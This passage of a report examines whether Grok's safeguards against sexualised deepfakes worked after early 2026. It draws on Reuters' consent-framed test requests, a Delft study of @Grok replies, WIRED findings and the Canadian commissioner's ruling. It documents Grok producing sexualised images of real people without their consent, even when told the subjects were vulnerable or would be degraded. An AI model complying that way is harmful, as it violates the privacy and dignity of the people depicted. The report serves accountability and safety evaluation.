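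A reporter at The Verge also got Grok to undress pictures of himself on the app, on the website and in the chat window inside X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. He paid nothing, and the website did not require an account. The result inside X is the most damaging for the company, because X had promised a geoblock for "Grok in X" as well as the @Grok account, though only in places where such images are illegal.

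### Reuters' two rounds of requests

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a larger test by Reuters. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and made up stories in which the person pictured had not agreed.

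| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Grok described a request as inappropriate in only seven cases. When it failed to produce the requested image, it more often returned an error, gave no answer or showed an invented person.

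Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate in the second round reflected a change to Grok or chance. If Grok had not changed and each request was independent, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. The test is therefore weak evidence that Grok improved between the two rounds, but much better evidence that it was still failing two weeks after the announcement.

In Malaysia, Fahmi had announced on 23 January that MCMC had confirmed several safety measures were working, and in the Philippines, Paraiso had said CICC was satisfied with xAI's safeguards. Less than a week after Fahmi's announcement, Grok was complying with two-thirds of the kind of requests those safeguards should have stopped, at least in Britain and the United States. Indonesia restored access four days after the second round ended.

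The reporters also tried the same or nearly the same requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. Kompas had earlier got a response from Gemini to a request for a bikini edit, so the rivals were not perfect. But the comparison makes it hard for xAI to argue that current technology could not have prevented Grok's failures.

### The March limit on free users

By 19 March xAI had limited Imagine, the image and video generator in standalone Grok, to paying users. Free users could still make a limited number of images in the ordinary chat window, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

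X had applied the same measure to @Grok in January, with the same weakness. The change probably reduced casual misuse more than the national blocks had. In January, people could use the Grok website to undress a person in a photograph without creating an account. After the change, they usually had to pay. Nobody seems to have measured the effect, and xAI gave the commissioner no figures for standalone Grok.

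### What @Grok posted in February and March

The most thorough study of @Grok after the restrictions is *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, by Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) of Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Between 19 February and 27 March, they used ten accounts to visit @Grok's replies page at random times each day and save the latest public exchanges. They collected about two million conversations. @Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available for 50,041.

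They found the sexual deepfakes in two steps:

1. An AI model compared the user's request with the original and generated images. It flagged 2,643 conversations in which the user had apparently asked for a sexualised image of a real person and @Grok had supplied it.
2. One researcher checked all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526 of them.

The confirmed cases made up 3.05% of the analysable conversations. In 57 cases, users presented themselves as the person pictured, so they may have consented. Excluding those leaves 1,469 cases, or 2.94%. The daily share was usually in the low single digits but once rose slightly above 6%, and cases continued throughout the five weeks.

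The true share could be higher. To check the AI model, three of the researchers labelled 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had cleared. The scores they report imply that it missed about one case among the 100 it cleared. The model cleared roughly 47,400 conversations in the full set, so if it missed 1% of those too, there would be about 470 more cases and the share would be about 4%. However, a single miss is too little evidence to estimate the rate with any confidence. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some cases, but they expect the number to be small.

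The 3% figure is the share of image-producing conversations that contained a sexual deepfake. It leaves out conversations in which @Grok refused and posted no image, so it is not a failure rate and cannot be used to tell whether @Grok refused nearly all requests for such images or hardly any.

The study also doesn't compare @Grok before and after the restrictions. The researchers collected all their data after the changes of 9 and 14 January, and say they can't determine whether the problem had grown or shrunk. Their 3% isn't comparable with Bouchaud's 53% from the New Year, because Bouchaud counted everyone in minimal attire, including invented people and users' pictures of themselves. The AI Forensics figures for the turn of the year and mid-January are a better comparison, because the group measured the same thing both times. Those figures show a large fall, but the Delft study shows that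 a steady flow remained.

The requests had also moved away from the ones X had singled out. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear, the typical request in January. Users more often asked Grok to make clothes more revealing or to add other sexualised outfits. A filter aimed mainly at bikinis would therefore miss most of what the researchers found.

About 81% of the people pictured looked female. The AI model classed 23% as private individuals, though it matched the researchers' judgement of people's public roles only about half the time. The well-known people who appeared most often included Indian actors, a Turkish media figure and a Korean pop artist. Nobody from Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines appears in the paper's description of that list, but the list covers only the most frequent names.

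The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, and nine of those accounts were responsible for about 310 cases, a fifth of the total. This finding is the hardest for X to excuse, because X would not have needed better AI to find and suspend nine such accounts. These users made their requests in public, and X should also have had their payment details, since @Grok was making images only for subscribers by then.

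The researchers had asked X for data in late 2025 under the EU law that lets researchers study risks on large platforms, but X refused. They used their own accounts instead, which probably broke X's rules.

### WIRED's findings in June

In April, after NBC reported that people were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok, X's safety account repeated that the company prohibited them. Two months later, reporters reviewed hundreds of public links to images and videos on the Grok website and found that dozens led to sexualised material, according to WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026). Some of it was animated or showed invented people, but some was photorealistic and depicted celebrities and a member of the US Congress.

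These pages were undated, so some of the material could have predated the restrictions. But users had posted some of the links on X within days of the report, so the company was at least still hosting the material and letting it circulate. The links were also a poor sample of what people were making, because Grok does not publish these creations by default.

The material became unavailable after WIRED asked the companies about it. MCMC had rejected the same reactive approach in January, when X told it that users could report bad images.

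### The Canadian commissioner's view of the safeguards

On 11 June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. The companies argued that users were responsible for what they asked Grok to make. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it to the public as a business.

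By then, the companies had added several safeguards, including better detection of requests to remove clothing and of images of minors. The commissioner called this encouraging but concluded that the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked, and treated the complaint as unresolved. The commissioner based this conclusion on the companies' submissions and public information, not on new tests of Grok.

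X and xAI offered only weak evidence that the safeguards worked. X said in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not give the starting number. If that number was in the millions, half of it would still be very large. xAI could not provide a count of harmful deepfakes from standalone Grok because it had no reliable way to produce one. The documents that satisfied MCMC in January therefore probably contained no such count for the service Malaysia had blocked.

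According to the commissioner's report, clicking the "Edit image" button on X sent the user to the Grok website, which made the edit. The national blocks may therefore have disabled the button for anyone whose provider was blocking that website, even though X stayed open. This routing also helps explain why limits on the @Grok account alone did not affect the button.

The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that it was safe, but they refused. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) notes that he has no power to compel or fine them. The companies did agree to yearly audits by an independent body, regular monitoring, and quarterly reports with statistics on how well their safeguards worked. Although Canada had never blocked Grok, these promises are,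 on paper, more useful than any that the three Southeast Asian governments are known to have obtained.

### Allegations by Virginia and Oregon

The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under state consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to win users for a product that was lagging behind its rivals (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The states also allege that the companies misled users about safety. Virginia had warned the companies in October that it might sue (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies*).

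No court has ruled on these claims. SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok, and that it suspends those users' accounts and reports them to the police.

In OPB's account, *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), the allegations mainly concern how the companies built and launched Grok, so they add little about whether the later safeguards held. The lawsuits could eventually produce better evidence, because American courts can order companies to hand over internal records.

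### What the three governments did with this evidence

When they restored access, all three governments promised to keep monitoring Grok. Carmona reported Indonesia's promise, and Bernama reported Malaysia's. The Philippine agencies said they would check whether xAI kept its promises to police itself, according to the Daily Tribune.

Since then, none of the three governments seems to have published a test, inspection or warning about Grok, or publicly threatened to block it again. Reuters asked MCMC and CICC about its results, but neither responded. Manila Bulletin had reported that CICC and xAI would meet formally to settle the terms of Grok's return, but there is no public record of what they agreed.

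Officials probably stopped paying close attention once the scandal had faded and complaints had slowed. They may have tested Grok privately or raised problems with the company in confidence, but all three governments had faced questions about lifting the blocks, so a test that Grok passed would have been worth announcing.

The regulators had the means to test the safeguards. Reuters' second round of tests needed only nine people and 43 requests over two days. Indonesia's Regulation 5 requires companies to give the authorities access to systems and data for supervision, so Komdigi could have asked for the records that X had refused to give the Delft researchers. MCMC documented tens of thousands of gambling reports that year for its case against Google.

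### No published test from Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines

The table shows where people tested or sampled Grok after the announcement of 14 January.

| Tester | Location | Route | Amount tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED, January | Britain and US | Website | Two images of men | Grok undressed both |
| Bouchaud, January | Not stated | Website | Not stated | A bikini edit and photorealistic nudity |
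| The Verge | Britain in its first tests | App, website and chat window in X | Not stated | Grok undressed the reporter on all three |
| Reuters, January | Britain and US | Private use, route not stated | 98 requests | 74 sexualised images |
| Fontana and colleagues | Public posts, no country recorded | @Grok account | 50,041 conversations with images | 1,526 sexual deepfakes |
| WIRED, June | Not stated | Public links on the website | Hundreds of links | Dozens sexualised |

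No one appears to have published a test from any of the three countries after access returned. Tests run elsewhere may not show how Grok behaved there, because it could have been stricter in Jakarta or Manila than in New York. X and xAI had promised geoblocks in places where such images are illegal, and Philippine officials had described changes made specifically for their market.

The British results are the best available substitute, because X had confirmed that it was applying its geoblock there. An X spokesperson told WIRED they understood that it covered both the app and the website. Yet journalists at three outlets made sexualised images from Britain within days. But one British forum user complained that Grok was now blocking everything on four accounts, so the geoblock may have worked for some people and not others. If it was that unreliable in a country whose government was threatening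 to ban X, there is little reason to assume it worked better in Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines.
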